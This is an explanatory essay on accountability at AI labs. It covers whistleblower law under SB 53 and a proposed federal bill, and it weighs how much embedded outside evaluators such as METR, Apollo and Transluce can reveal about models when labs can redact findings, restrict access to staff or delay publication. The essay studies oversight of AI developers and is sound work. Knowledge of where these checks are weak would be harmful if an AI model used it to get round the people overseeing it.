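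Such a report can harm people who have no chance to reply in it. Colleagues may recognise an employee it doesn't name, and witnesses may say less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper. A company that publishes one can also lose the right to keep its lawyers' work out of court. CBS News reports that in the October 2026 dispute, OpenAI's reply to the three dismissed researchers used their first names. This revealed little, because they had already identified themselves. The reply also gave the public no evidence with which to judge the accusation.

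Larkfield could protect most of these interests by leaving out names and publishing a finding on each allegation, the rules that applied and their dates, and the number of people interviewed. Larkfield would be more credible if it promised to do this before the investigation began, because a company that waits for the result can choose to publish only the reports that clear it.

### Whistleblower law

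California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a developer has violated SB 53.

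The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's head of testing would qualify, but somebody who trained models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, so it doesn't protect an employee who gives a memo to a newspaper or an outside researcher.

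If the head of testing sued, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The burden would then shift to Larkfield, which has the personnel files, to prove by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Most of the information revealed under SB 53's whistleblower rules reaches officials rather than the public. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. Other parts of the law help ordinary readers more. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Anyone could use these publications to find out whether Larkfield had rewritten its policy in May.

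Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees and let them take complaints to the Department of Labor and then to court. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it as of early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

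Such laws also create difficulties for employers. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a weak report to gain protection, and a company may then hesitate to dismiss her even for good reasons. Requiring her to have reasonable grounds for her belief reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab and sees confidential material but is employed by someone else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.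 Anthropic can't veto those conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

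These terms are better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement counted as confidential. Because the terms were confidential, readers might not even learn what a tester had agreed to leave out.

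Apollo Research now has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce lists its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states that it is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
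|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Company's control over publication | Can require redactions but can't veto a report | Can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

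#### What METR found at Anthropic

An evaluator can add to a company's own account, as METR did with Anthropic's. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

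A fact-checker would have passed the public wording because it was consistent with the private estimate, but only someone who had read both could see how much doubt it left out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

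Readers have a harder time seeing the evidence behind these judgements. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

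A reader therefore still has to trust METR's judgement. But she knows that evidence is missing, roughly what it concerns and who withheld it, which is far more than she could learn from a company's silence. Some reports have required less trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where noted. When METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected the company to make changes, it published both versions and an appendix on the differences.

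#### Independence and access to staff

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is only modest evidence of independence, because the two agreed on the more important question of how high the risk was.

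OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

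*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it makes the evidence that matters most in a safety dispute the hardest to publish. If a tester told Apollo that executives had ignored her warning, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document before it could publish her claim.

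Goodfire, an evaluator that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer without telling the public much.

An evaluator could make the underlying argument depend less on one person's word, although none of these agreements is designed to establish why a company dismissed somebody. If METR had watched Larkfield's 50 trials, the head of testing wouldn't be the only person outside the company's control who could testify to the four failures.

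#### Secrets, security and delay

Every outside organisation that holds a lab's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

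Trade secrets are harder to weigh. A training method that would help a rival catch up is commercially valuable, and publishing it could also intensify the race that safety staff worry about. Anthropic's reason for its redactions could therefore be sincere and also serve its commercial interests. A third party that sees the full text can check whether the redactions are justified. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but readers also have to trust the committee's judgement.

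The power to delay a report can matter as much as the power to redact it. If an evaluator finished a critical report in May and Larkfield could hold it back until July, the public would read it after the model's June release. A short, fixed limit on delays would give the company time to repair a security flaw without letting it choose the publication date, and a published log of its requests for delay would let readers see whether it had tried to.
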